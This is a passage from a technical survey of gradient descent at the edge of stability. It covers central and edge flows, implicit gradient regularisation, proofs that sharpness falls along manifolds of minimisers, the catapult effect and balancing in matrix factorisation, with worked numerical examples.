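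The cap can also prevent a run from reaching any minimum. At η = 1.2 the threshold is 1.67, which is lower than the sharpness of every minimum of this loss. From a = b = 0.1, the central flow follows gradient flow until the sharpness reaches 1.67 at a = b = 0.943. It stops there, with a loss of 0.006, because lowering the loss further would raise the sharpness. Gradient descent from the same start never settles, and ends up alternating between a = b = 1.140 and a = b = 0.731.

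| At η = 1.2 | Central flow | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a (and of b) | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| Average squared distance from the mean | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| Average observed loss | 0.068 | 0.076 |

The agreement is rough but reasonable for such a large learning rate, at which each swing covers a good part of the landscape.

### Accuracy on neural networks

Cohen and colleagues started gradient descent, the central flow and gradient flow from the same parameters and compared them throughout training. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision Transformer on a subset of CIFAR-10, and three sequence models (an LSTM, a Transformer and a Mamba network) on a sorting task. They trained each network separately with squared loss and with cross-entropy.

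In general, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent while gradient flow drifted away. It also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the network's outputs. In the image Transformer, the predicted covariance Σ, which Cohen and colleagues did not fit to the oscillations, matched the measured oscillations even with three eigenvalues at the threshold. Just after the sharpness reached 2/η, however, the central flow was farther from gradient descent than gradient flow was, because the central flow starts to hold the sharpness down immediately, whereas gradient descent does so only after its oscillation has grown.

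The approximation has several known weaknesses:

- **Large learning rates.** The error grows faster as η increases. At very large η, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which the central flow never does.
- **Cross-entropy.** Fourth-order and higher terms, which the derivation drops, can make the flow mispredict Σ, and very large spikes can throw a run off the predicted path. Both problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss.
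- **Kinked activations.** Accuracy fell as Cohen and colleagues gradually changed a network's activation function from GELU, which is smooth, to ReLU.
- **Cost.** Each step of the simulation needs the top eigenvectors and third derivatives, and the cost grows with the square of the number of eigenvalues at the threshold. They could only test small networks on small datasets.

The original theory also covers only full-batch training without momentum. It is unclear whether SGD, which uses random batches, oscillates around a single deterministic path. Regis and Chewi have since derived central flows for momentum methods and tested them on neural networks.

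The derivation is informal, but Berthier has partly justified it. His expansion uses a parameter ε₀ that scales the slope along the valley floor. The central flow is the leading term as ε₀ goes to zero, with time rescaled to match, and σ² is the average squared oscillation over one cycle of self-stabilisation. The usual limit of η going to zero would not work, because the sharpness never reaches 2/η once η is small enough. However, Berthier assumes, without deriving it, that the limiting path stays in the stable region.

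Gradient descent stays close to gradient flow while the sharpness is below the threshold, but Cohen and colleagues regard this as unexplained. The proven bounds on the distance between the two grow exponentially with time and far exceed the actual distance.

### Keeping the cycles

The central flow averages over the sign flips and also over the slower cycles of self-stabilisation. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, averages over the flips alone. His model follows the centre θ̄ of the oscillation, its direction u and its size x:

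dθ̄/dt = −½(∇L(θ̄ + xu) + ∇L(θ̄ − xu))

du/dt = 2(H − (uᵀHu)I)u

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

H and S are evaluated at the centre, and one gradient descent step again takes time η. The centre moves against the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation. The second equation is a continuous version of power iteration, which turns u towards the top eigenvector. The third is the equation X′ = XY of Damian and colleagues, where Y is the excess sharpness S − 2/η.

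For small x, the average gradient in the first equation is ∇L + ½x²∇S, as in the central flow but with x² in place of σ². The central flow computes σ² directly from the current derivatives, while in Edge Flow x takes time to grow. The sharpness therefore overshoots 2/η and oscillates around it before settling, as it does in real training. The limit on sharpness follows from the equations, so Marion does not have to impose it.

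An oscillation that starts at exactly zero stays at zero, so the simulation needs a minimum size for x. It also needs numerical time steps, each of which takes two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, or about three times the compute of a gradient descent step.

Marion tested Edge Flow with a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision Transformer, each with squared loss and cross-entropy. The networks had between 293,000 and 661,000 parameters and trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. In all six set-ups, Edge Flow tracked the path of gradient descent and reproduced the overshoot and the damped swings in sharpness. He ran the central flow only for the convolutional network with squared loss, where the two flows stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent.

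Simulating the swings in detail therefore adds little to long-run accuracy. Their timing was also somewhat off when Marion split each gradient descent step into eight smaller ones. Berthier judges that Edge Flow and similar models improve only slightly on the central flow, because their cycles often have the wrong size or phase.

Edge Flow is more useful for studying the loss spikes at the onset of the edge of stability. In a small fully connected network, Marion found that splitting each step of the centre into smaller ones suppressed the spike without changing how the sharpness settled. He concludes that the spike occurs because the steps are too coarse when the path turns sharply. At η = 0.4, gradient descent diverged within a few steps, while Edge Flow simulated with four smaller steps kept training. A larger minimum for x also reduced the overshoot and the spike, because the oscillation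 had less room to grow. Marion suggests adding a little noise along the top eigenvector in large-scale training, but he has not tested this at that scale.

An earlier model in *Rod Flow* (2026) treats two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod whose centre and extent change smoothly. It tracked gradient descent closely on the loss √(1 + (xy)²) when started near a minimum that was too sharp. But when Marion tested it on a small network, the sharpness along the model's path rose past the threshold, as it does under gradient flow. He attributes this to the rod's length depending mostly on the ordinary gradient before the oscillation begins, so that crossing the threshold does not make it grow exponentially. Regis and Chewi later corrected the equations so that the rod follows the transition. They also showed that the central flow is rod flow averaged over the cycles of self-stabilisation.

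### The older idea of a gradient penalty

Before this work, David Barrett and Benoit Dherin had proposed in 2021 that the finite steps of gradient descent act as a penalty on the squared gradient norm. They called the effect implicit gradient regularisation. After time η, gradient flow arrives at approximately θ − η∇L + ½η²H∇L, while one step of gradient descent lands at θ − η∇L. Adding −½ηH∇L to the velocity of the flow removes this difference. Since ∇‖∇L‖² = 2H∇L, the corrected flow is gradient flow on the modified loss

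L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The correction works well when η times the curvature is small. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the distance from the minimum of a quadratic with curvature λ in one step, or in time η for the flows.

| ηλ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.819 | 0.803 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.018 |

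At the edge of stability, ηλ is about 2 along the top eigenvector. Gradient descent keeps oscillating along this eigenvector, while the corrected flow removes the displacement even faster than gradient flow does.

This also removes the force that holds the sharpness down. At a distance x up the valley wall, the squared gradient norm is about S²x², so the penalty favours lower sharpness as long as x is not zero. But the corrected flow quickly shrinks x to almost zero, and this part of the penalty becomes negligible. The sharpness can then rise past 2/η, as it can under gradient flow.

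Adding more corrections of the same kind does not solve the problem. To match gradient descent exactly, the distance would have to decay at the rate −log(1 − ηλ) = ηλ + (ηλ)²/2 + (ηλ)³/3 + … per step. The gradient penalty supplies the second term, but the series diverges once ηλ reaches 1. Above 1, the factor 1 − ηλ is negative, and no real exponential can equal it. Cohen and colleagues found that, on neural networks, the corrected flow improved slightly on gradient flow below the threshold but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the gap between gradient flow and gradient descent arises. They add that a 2023 flow by Rosca and colleagues, which uses complex numbers to represent oscillation, also cannot track the long-term path there.

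## Proofs that sharpness falls along a set of minimisers

The central flow stops the sharpness from rising above 2/η but does not lower it further. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, proved that two modified forms of gradient descent, when near a manifold of minimisers, drift along it towards lower sharpness, however low the sharpness already is. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, proved something similar for networks with normalisation layers and weight decay. Neither result covers plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, though work from 2025 and 2026 comes closer.

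### Two algorithms that cannot settle

Let Γ be a manifold of minimisers with zero loss. Gradient descent can settle at any point of Γ with sharpness below 2/η, because the gradient, and therefore the step, shrinks near Γ. Arora and colleagues chose two algorithms whose steps do not shrink.

Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖

Normalised gradient descent takes steps of length η, and is the same as gradient descent with learning rate η/‖∇L‖. This learning rate grows without limit as the gradient vanishes, so every minimum with positive sharpness eventually becomes unstable.

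The other algorithm is ordinary gradient descent on √L. At a small signed distance h from Γ along the top eigenvector u, the loss is about ½Sh², so √L is about |h|√(S/2). The square root turns the rounded valley into a V whose walls have slope √(S/2) all the way down, so the iterate overshoots the bottom however small η is.

### Towards the manifold, then along it

Training has two phases when η is small. The iterate first follows gradient flow, and after about 1/η steps it is within a distance of order η of the point on Γ where the flow ends. It then jumps back and forth across Γ while drifting along it. The drift is of order η² per step, so covering a fixed distance takes about 1/η² steps.

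The third-order term behind self-stabilisation gives the direction of the drift. At distance h from Γ the gradient is approximately Shu + ½h²∇S, and its length is approximately S|h|. A normalised step therefore moves the iterate by η across the valley and by

−½η|h| · ∇_Γ S/S = −½η|h| · ∇_Γ log S

along it, where ∇_Γ is the part of the gradient tangent to Γ. Because each jump has length η, the distances |h| on the two sides of the valley add up to η. Two consecutive steps thus move the iterate by −½η²∇_Γ log S, or −¼η²∇_Γ log S per step.

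On √L, the jumps have length η√(S/2), and the same calculation gives −⅛η²∇_Γ S per step. If τ is η² times the number of steps, the limiting flows are

dθ/dτ = −¼∇_Γ log S(θ) for normalised gradient descent on L

dθ/dτ = −⅛∇_Γ S(θ) for gradient descent on √L

Both are gradient flows that minimise the sharpness within Γ. Unlike the central flow, they have no threshold below which the push stops.

To make this rigorous, Arora and colleagues track Φ(θ), the point that gradient flow would reach from θ. A small move along the gradient doesn't change Φ to first order, so a step of length η changes it by about the second-order term, ½η²∂²Φ(u, u). They prove that ∂²Φ(u, u) = −½∇_Γ log S on Γ, which again gives the factor ¼.

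### Why the jumps line up with the top eigenvector

The calculation assumes that the iterate jumps along u. To see why it does, take a quadratic loss ½xᵀAx with eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ … > 0 and let z = Ax/η be the gradient divided by η. Normalised gradient descent becomes

z ← z − Az/‖z‖

so each step multiplies the component of z along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − λᵢ/‖z‖. When ‖z‖ is less than λ₁/2, the factor for the top component is below −1, and it is larger in magnitude than any other component's. The top component then grows faster than all the others.

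The top component shrinks when ‖z‖ is above λ₁/2. Arora and colleagues prove that, after an initial period, the norm never stays above λ₁/2 for more than one step. They also prove that the top component never decreases from one step with norm at most λ₁/2 to the next such step. Since it is also bounded, it must converge over these steps, which is possible only if the angle between z and the top eigenvector goes to zero. In the limit, z alternates between Cλ₁ and (C − 1)λ₁ along that eigenvector, for some C between 0 and 1.

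Not every value of C is stable. Over two steps, a small component with eigenvalue qλ₁ is multiplied by

1 − q(1 − q)/(C(1 − C))

For q = ½ this factor has magnitude below 1 only if C lies between about 0.146 and 0.854. Outside that range the iterate jumps very unevenly, with one landing point close to the bottom of the valley, and any small sideways displacement grows until the jumps have become more even.

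Near Γ the loss is only approximately quadratic, so the top component can slowly shrink until the jumps become this uneven. Without any sideways displacement, nothing would correct them, so the theorem adds a tiny random one from time to time.

### What the theorem assumes

The conditions are:

- **Smoothness.** L has four continuous derivatives, and Γ is a smooth manifold of local minimisers.
- **Constant rank.** The Hessian has the same rank everywhere on Γ, and this rank equals the number of directions perpendicular to Γ. The loss thus curves upwards in every direction that leaves the manifold.
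- **Eigengap.** The top eigenvalue is strictly larger than the second at every point of Γ, so that ∇S exists.
- **Small learning rate.** The results hold as η goes to zero with the loss and the starting point fixed. They do not give a value of η that is small enough for a particular network.
- **Noise.** The algorithm adds noise of size about η¹⁰⁰ once every η^(−0.1) steps or so.
- **Alignment at the start.** When the drift begins, the displacement along the top eigenvector must be at least of order η, and the jumps must not be too uneven.

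Up to any time for which the flow has a solution, Φ(θ) then stays within a distance of order η from the flow for normalised gradient descent, and of order √η for gradient descent on √L, with probability close to 1.

At η = 0.01 the noise is around 10⁻²⁰⁰, far below the rounding error of ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Arora and colleagues regard it as a technical requirement of their proof and added none in their experiments.

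They also show that both algorithms stay at the edge of stability. In normalised gradient descent, the effective learning rate at height h is η/(S|h|), so its product with the sharpness is η/|h|. The heights at any two consecutive steps add up to η, so this product is at least 2 on at least one of them. The sum of √L over the two steps is about η√(S/2). The loss oscillates from step to step, but its overall level falls because the sharpness falls.

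To test the theory on a larger network, they trained a VGG-16 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss, replacing its ReLU units and max-pooling with smooth alternatives. With both algorithms, the sharpness fell late in training, the gradient became almost parallel to the top eigenvector, and the effective learning rate times the sharpness hovered around 2.

To test this quantitatively, they trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST digits until the loss was about 10⁻³, then ran both normalised gradient descent and a simulation of the limiting flow from that point. The two runs had nearly the same sharpness, Hessian trace and test loss throughout, and their parameters stayed close. This is good evidence that the flow is accurate near Γ. In ordinary training, however, the sharpness is already limited long before the loss is close to zero, and the theorem does not apply at that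 stage.

### The worked example

The loss L(x, y) = (1 + x²)y² is zero on the whole line y = 0, so Γ is the x-axis. The Hessian there has entries 0 for x and 2(1 + x²) for y, so

S(x, 0) = 2(1 + x²)

The flattest minimum is the origin, with sharpness 2. The derivative of log S is 2x/(1 + x²) and that of S is 4x. Multiplying by −¼ and −⅛ gives the two flows:

dx/dτ = −x/(2(1 + x²)) for normalised gradient descent

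dx/dτ = −x/2 for gradient descent on √L

We can check the flow for normalised gradient descent directly from the algorithm. The gradient of L is (2xy², 2(1 + x²)y), and when y is small its length is about 2(1 + x²)|y|. One step therefore moves y by η, towards zero and past it, and changes x by −ηx|y|/(1 + x²). Over two consecutive steps, the values of |y| add up to η, so x changes by −η²x/(1 + x²). The average change per step is −η²x/(2(1 + x²)), which matches the flow.

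With η = 0.1 and a starting point of (1, 0.03), the first step lowers x by 0.0015 and takes y to −0.070. The second lowers x by 0.0035 and returns y to 0.030. The total drop in x is 0.0050, which matches the predicted 0.01 × 1/2.

Both flows have exact solutions. The table shows how long each takes to go from x = 2, where the sharpness is 10, to x = 1, where it is 4.

| Algorithm | Time τ | Steps at η = 0.1 | Steps at η = 0.01 |
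|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised gradient descent on L | 4.39 | 439 | 43,900 |
| Gradient descent on √L | 1.39 | 139 | 13,900 |

The normalised version is slower at large x because it follows the slope of log S, which flattens out as x grows.

Plain gradient descent on L, by contrast, barely reduces the sharpness. At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and a run from (2, 0.1) multiplies y by 0.9 at each step. As y decays, x moves only from 2 to 1.998, and the run converges to a minimum with sharpness 9.98. More steps would not help, because the gradient along the x-axis is proportional to y², which goes to zero.

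### Normalisation layers and weight decay

Lyu and colleagues kept ordinary gradient descent with a fixed learning rate and used two common features of neural network training to keep the oscillation going. Because a normalisation layer rescales whatever it receives, multiplying the weights that feed into it by a positive number has no effect on the output. Lyu and colleagues assume that this holds for all the parameters together, so L(cθ) = L(θ) for every c > 0. Weight decay shrinks the parameters a little at every step:

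θ ← (1 − ηκ)θ − η∇L(θ)

where κ is a small positive coefficient.

With this loss, plain sharpness says little about the function that the network computes. Differentiating L(cθ) = L(θ) twice shows that doubling all the weights halves the gradient and divides the Hessian by four. Lyu and colleagues therefore measure the sharpness after rescaling the parameters to length 1. This is the spherical sharpness:

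S°(θ) = S(θ/‖θ‖)

Rescaling the weights doesn't change it. Only the direction φ = θ/‖θ‖ matters, and substituting it into the update gives gradient descent on the unit sphere. Each step moves φ by −η̃∇L(φ) and then rescales the result to length 1, with an effective learning rate of

η̃ = η/((1 − ηκ)‖θ‖²)

Shorter weights thus mean a larger effective learning rate and a lower threshold 2/η̃ for the spherical sharpness.

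The length of the weights depends on the balance between weight decay and the gradient. The loss doesn't change along θ, so the gradient is perpendicular to θ, and Pythagoras gives

‖θ′‖² = (1 − ηκ)²‖θ‖² + η²‖∇L(θ)‖²

Near a minimiser the gradient is tiny, so weight decay shrinks the weights and the effective learning rate η̃ rises. With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.0005, it rises by about 0.01% per step and doubles in about 6,900 steps. Eventually 2/η̃ drops to the spherical sharpness and φ starts to oscillate. The oscillation increases the gradients, which lengthen the weights and lower η̃ again. This feedback keeps η̃ close to the edge of stability. As the oscillation pushes φ towards flatter minimisers, weight decay raises η̃ further, so 2/η̃ falls along with the spherical sharpness.

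A short calculation gives the speed. Let h be the size of the oscillation and g = ∇_Γ log S°. At the threshold η̃ is about 2/S°, so a step moves φ along Γ by −½η̃h²∇_Γ S° = −h²g, which lowers log S° by h²‖g‖². To stay at the threshold, log η̃ has to rise by the same amount. By the formula for the length it rises by 2ηκ − η̃²‖∇L(φ)‖², and since ‖∇L(φ)‖ is about S°|h|, this equals 2ηκ − 4h². Setting the two equal gives h² = 2ηκ/(4 + ‖g‖²), and with τ equal to ηκ times the number of steps,

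dφ/dτ = −2g/(4 + ‖g‖²)

This is the flow in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues. In an actual run, h and η̃ move in cycles like those of self-stabilisation, and the proof shows that replacing h² by its average over a cycle causes only a small error. φ stays within about (ηκ)^(1/4) of the flow for on the order of 1/(ηκ) steps.

The theorem assumes a manifold Γ of minimisers on the sphere with constant Hessian rank and a distinct top eigenvalue, and it holds as ηκ goes to zero. Training starts close to Γ with η̃ near the threshold and a small random displacement, and has no added noise after that. A separate theorem shows that if a run is already close to a suitable minimiser, weight decay brings it to the threshold.

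### What lower spherical sharpness selects

Lyu and colleagues identify the minimiser the flow reaches in linear regression with batch normalisation on the output and more input dimensions than training examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly. At each exact fit, the spherical sharpness is a constant times ‖w̃‖², where w̃ is the weight vector of the equivalent ordinary linear model. Lowering the spherical sharpness therefore shortens w̃, and they prove that from any starting point the flow converges to the shortest w̃ that fits the data. Gradient flow, by contrast, can end at any exact fit.

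On CIFAR-10 they trained a VGG-11 in which all parameters were scale-invariant, using full-batch gradient descent with weight decay. The network fitted every training image after about 680 steps. Over roughly the next 47,000 steps, the spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy eventually rose to 84.3%. Without weight decay, test accuracy stopped at 66.4%, and the spherical sharpness stopped changing once the loss was small. These runs support the predicted fall in sharpness, but the largest gain in accuracy came during the instability, which the theorem does not describe.

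Most networks have some parameters that are not scale-invariant, typically in the output layer. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) tracks the weights of a network with two scale-invariant layers and an output layer that is not. At a learning rate of 0.03 and four strengths of weight decay, the norms of the two scale-invariant layers shrank far more than that of the output layer. The first part of the mechanism therefore also holds for the normalised layers of a mixed network, but the proof that sharpness falls does not apply there.

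### Plain gradient descent near a valley of minimisers

At a fixed learning rate with neither normalisation nor weight decay, oscillation lowers the sharpness only while it lasts. For the loss (1 + x²)y² at η = 0.25, the stability threshold 2/η is 8, so the minimum at (2, 0), where the sharpness is 10, is unstable. In a run from (2, 0.1), the oscillation grows for five steps, until |y| is about 0.50, and x falls quickly. Once the sharpness at (x, 0) has dropped below 8, the oscillation dies out, and the run converges to x = 1.27. The sharpness there is about 5.2, well below the threshold but above the flattest minimum's sharpness of 2.

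MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proved that this pattern is general for squared loss on a single number. Near Γ, each step moves the nearest point on the manifold by about −½ηh²∇_Γ S. In suitable coordinates the displacement h across the valley follows

h ← (1 − ηS)h + h³

up to higher-order terms. The result depends on how η compares with 2/S*, where S* is the sharpness of the flattest minimum.

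| Learning rate | Oscillation | Where the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/S* | May grow at first, then dies out exponentially | A minimum with sharpness below 2/η, generally above S* |
| Exactly 2/S* | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step | The flattest minimum |
| Slightly above 2/S* | Settles at a size proportional to √(ηS* − 2) | A two-step cycle centred on the flattest minimum |

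The drift along Γ is proportional to h². At a learning rate of exactly 2/S*, h² shrinks at the rate 1/t, and the sum of 1/t is infinite, so the drift can carry the run to the flattest minimum. At learning rates below 2/S*, the sum of h² is finite, and the run stops before reaching that minimum.

For the two-parameter loss ½(ab − 1)², S* is 2, so the dividing line is η = 1. The run at η = 1.2 that ended up alternating between a = b = 1.140 and a = b = 0.731 is an example of the cycle.

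A model with a single output and a single training example is too simple to represent a network. MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, extended all three cases to squared loss with any number of examples and outputs. Their result allows the flattest minima to form a manifold of their own. The oscillation along the top eigenvector behaves as before, and displacements along the other curved directions shrink exponentially. They also fixed a flawed step in the 2025 proof.

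MacDonald and Vidal's conditions are stricter than those of Arora and colleagues. The top eigenvalue must be distinct near the flattest minima, and the sharpness must rise quadratically in every direction along Γ that leaves the set of flattest minima. There is also a condition on the third and fourth derivatives across the valley, which the loss (1 + x²)y² fails because it is exactly quadratic in y at x = 0. On that line, gradient descent with η above 1 diverges instead of settling into a cycle. MacDonald and Vidal verify all the conditions for deep matrix factorisation, where a product of matrices must equal a given matrix, provided that the given matrix has full rank and a distinct largest singular value and that no layer is narrower than the output.

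These theorems need neither a modified loss nor added noise, but they describe only runs that start close to the flattest minima, with a learning rate close to 2/S*. MacDonald and Vidal do not think the theorems explain progressive sharpening or the edge of stability, except at the very end of training. The 2025 paper conjectures that ordinary training gets close enough to the manifold during progressive sharpening, but no one has proved this.

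### Classification losses

Cross-entropy raises another difficulty because it may have no finite minimiser. If the target is a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a finite minimiser exists, and Gan proves convergence for losses of the form l(xy), including this one. Plain gradient descent that starts slightly above the threshold drifts to flatter minima and converges with a sharpness just below 2/η.

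When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, the loss falls towards zero only as the weights grow to infinity, so there is no manifold of minimisers. In *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) replace the manifold with a straight line through parameter space along which the curvature decays. In the models they study, this line points in the max-margin direction, which separates the classes by the widest gap.

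They illustrate the mechanism with the loss e^(−x)y², whose sharpness on the x-axis is 2e^(−x). One step of gradient descent gives

x′ = x + ηe^(−x)y² and y′ = (1 − 2ηe^(−x))y

so a large |y| pushes x towards lower curvature. At η = 2 the threshold is 1, which the sharpness on the axis reaches at x = log 2, about 0.69. A run from (0, 0.1) jumps to y = −0.30, 0.88 and −2.00, while x goes to 0.02, 0.20 and 1.46. By the third step it is past the threshold, and it settles near x = 3.3, where the sharpness is about 0.07.

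In real classification losses, the ordinary gradient also pushes the weights along the line, and the oscillation speeds this up. Tarmoun and colleagues derive explicit bounds on the iterates before and after the run becomes stable. The run eventually converges to the max-margin direction, but at any finite training time, large steps can leave, and sometimes amplify, components perpendicular to it. Tarmoun and colleagues verify their conditions for logistic and cross-entropy losses, but only for linear classifiers on symmetric data.

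## Small models whose training path can be worked out

The theorems on manifolds of minimisers hold only close to a minimum or for very small learning rates. In a few tiny models, simple algebra gives the effect of every step, including large ones.

### One step on the two-parameter loss

Take L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² and let r = ab − 1 be the residual. The gradient is (rb, ra), so a step of gradient descent gives

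a′ = a − ηrb and b′ = b − ηra

When we square these, the term −2ηrab appears in both, so it cancels in the difference:

a′² − b′² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²)

Under gradient flow, a² and b² both change at the rate −2rab, so a² − b² stays constant. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022) points out that the same holds for any loss that depends only on the product of the two parameters.

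The imbalance a² − b² determines the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow reaches. At a minimum ab = 1, so (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4, and the sharpness a² + b² becomes

S = √((a² − b²)² + 4)

As long as η|r| is below √2, each step with a non-zero residual shrinks the imbalance and so moves the run toward a flatter minimum. If the residual decays smoothly from r₀, the factors 1 − η²r² lower the imbalance by a total fraction of about ηr₀²/(2S), so the effect is tiny at small learning rates.

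The effect is larger when the residual grows before it decays. At η = 0.5 the threshold 2/η is 4, and the minimum at (2, 0.5) has sharpness 4.25. The table shows gradient descent starting from (2, 0.55). Its fourth column gives the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from that step.

| Step | ab | a² − b² | Sharpness after gradient flow | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.100 | 3.698 | 4.204 | 0.0050 |
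| 5 | 0.842 | 3.628 | 4.143 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 1.190 | 3.491 | 4.023 | 0.0181 |
| 11 | 0.799 | 3.459 | 3.996 | 0.0202 |
| 20 | 1.114 | 3.237 | 3.805 | 0.0065 |
| Limit | 1 | 3.184 | 3.760 | 0 |

The product ab crosses 1 at every step. The loss quadruples by step 11, when the fourth column first drops below 4, and then decays. The run converges to about (1.863, 0.537).

The final sharpness is 0.24 below the threshold. To see why, let y = ηS − 2, with S taken from the fourth column. When y is small, |r| grows by a factor of about 1 + y per step, while y falls by about 2η²r². These changes keep η²r² + y²/2 roughly constant, so a run that starts with a tiny residual and a positive y ends at about −y, with its sharpness about as far below 2/η as it was above at the start. With y = 0.102 and r = 0.1 initially, the predicted final sharpness is 3.75.

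This is one pass of self-stabilisation without progressive sharpening. Nothing in the model pushes the sharpness back up, so the sharpness doesn't hover at 2/η as it does in neural networks.

### The catapult effect

If the initial sharpness is far above the threshold, the loss can rise by orders of magnitude before training settles. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020), Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues named this the catapult effect and worked it out for a linear network with one hidden layer of n units.

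In the simplest case, the network has two weight vectors u and v of length n and trains on one example with input 1 and target 0. Its output is f = u·v/√n and its loss is f²/2. Let

λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n

This is the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, and it equals the sharpness once f is zero. The following updates are exact:

f′ = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

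If n is large, the terms with f²/n are negligible at first. The starting value λ₀ then separates three cases:

- **η below 2/λ₀.** The output shrinks to zero and λ hardly changes.
- **η between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀.** The output grows exponentially until f² is comparable to n. By then the update for λ matters, and since ηλ is below 4, it lowers λ. Once λ is below 2/η, the output shrinks to zero.
- **η above 4/λ₀.** The update raises λ, which speeds up the growth of f, and the run diverges.

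In the middle case the output cannot grow forever, because the second update would then eventually make λ negative, which is impossible for a sum of squares.

For example, when n = 1,000, λ₀ = 2, η = 1.5 and f starts at 1, the output roughly doubles at each of the first few steps, and the loss rises from 0.5 to about 185 at step 5. By then λ has fallen to 1.52, and one step later it is 0.56, below the threshold 2/η = 1.33. The loss then decays to zero, and λ ends near 0.12, less than a tenth of the threshold. The number of steps before λ falls is proportional to log n, because f has to grow to about √n, so a wider network takes only a little longer.

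Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the three cases as predictions for real networks, using squared loss and SGD. In a fully connected ReLU network on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the loss spiked and λ fell below 2/η when η was between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀. The spike took fewer than ten steps. Divergence began at a higher learning rate than predicted, about 12/λ₀ for ReLU networks in general, a constant they did not derive. After the spike, the network behaved almost like a linear model again. When they linearised a small network after ten steps, the linear version reached the same accuracy as the original for learning rates up to about 4/λ₀.

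The theory assumes a wide network, squared loss and full-batch gradient descent. It describes the Gauss-Newton eigenvalue λ, which in wide networks is close but not identical to the sharpness. Lewkowycz and colleagues did not test cross-entropy or momentum. For deep linear networks with logistic or exponential loss, *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) found a similar effect that depends on how separable the data are.

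### Balancing in matrix factorisation

The two-parameter loss is the smallest case of factorising a matrix A into a product XYᵀ. Different pairs X and Y can give the same product, and the minima are sharpest when one factor is much larger than the other.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, first take A to be a positive number μ and the factors to be vectors x and y. The loss is ½(μ − x·y)², and its sharpness at a minimum is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖². They prove that gradient descent converges to a minimum from almost every starting point if

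η ≤ min{4/(‖x₀‖² + ‖y₀‖² + 4μ), 1/(3μ)}

When the run starts near a very unbalanced minimum, the first bound is nearly 4 divided by the sharpness there, the same limit as for the catapult. The proof shows that ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² falls at least every other step until the run enters a flatter region, where it then converges. The limit satisfies ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² ≤ 2/η, but linear stability already implies this bound, so the main achievement is proving convergence. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since with μ = 1 the run at η = 0.5 in the table above violates both bounds and still converges.

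Sharpness at the limit can also be far below 2/η. In one experiment with μ = 1, the two vectors started with lengths 18 and 0.09, and η was 0.0122, the largest value the theorem allows. The squared lengths initially added up to 324, while the threshold 2/η was about 164. At the end, the vectors differed in length by only 0.0154, so the final sharpness was 2.0002, just above the minimum possible value of 2.

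Wang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the best rank-one approximation of a multiple of the identity matrix. For a general square matrix A, they assume that the run converges and prove a bound of order 1/η on ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖². They expect something similar in neural networks but do not prove it.

When η is close to the largest value at which runs converge, the outcome becomes unpredictable. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* gives this largest value exactly for factorising a number. At that learning rate, arbitrarily small changes to the starting point can lead gradient descent to a saddle point or to minima of very different norm.

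### Deeper chains of single weights

Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, extend the argument about imbalance to any depth. Their model multiplies its input by D weights in turn, with loss ½(w₁w₂⋯w_D − 1)². They study the sharpness φ of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights, shown in the fourth column of the table above. They prove that φ never rises during training, even if the loss and the sharpness at the current weights oscillate.

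At a minimum of this loss the sharpness is Σ 1/wᵢ², which is lower when the weights are more equal. If we sort the weights by size, gradient flow preserves the differences between neighbouring squared weights. Kreisler and colleagues prove that gradient descent steps with finite η never widen these differences, so the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights never gets sharper during training.

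The theorem requires φ to be at most 2√2/η at the start. It also requires some bound B such that, from any point on the same gradient flow path where the product of the weights is between 0 and B, one gradient descent step keeps the product in that range. An arbitrary start may not meet these conditions, but in experiments with four weights they held in much of the region where φ falls steadily.

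A second theorem concerns the end of the run. If φ has dropped to (2 − δ)/η for some δ up to 0.4, and the loss is then at most δ²/200, φ never falls below (2/η)(1 − δ) afterward and the loss shrinks exponentially. The run therefore ends close to 2/η if δ is small. If the loss is still high when φ crosses 2/η, the remaining oscillation can push φ much lower.

If a schedule cuts the learning rate sharply, the rest of training roughly follows gradient flow, so the final sharpness is approximately φ at the time of the cut. Kreisler and colleagues also found that φ fell steadily while they trained fully connected networks, a VGG-11 with batch normalisation and a ResNet-20, but they have no proof for these networks.

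### How the loss function changes the outcome

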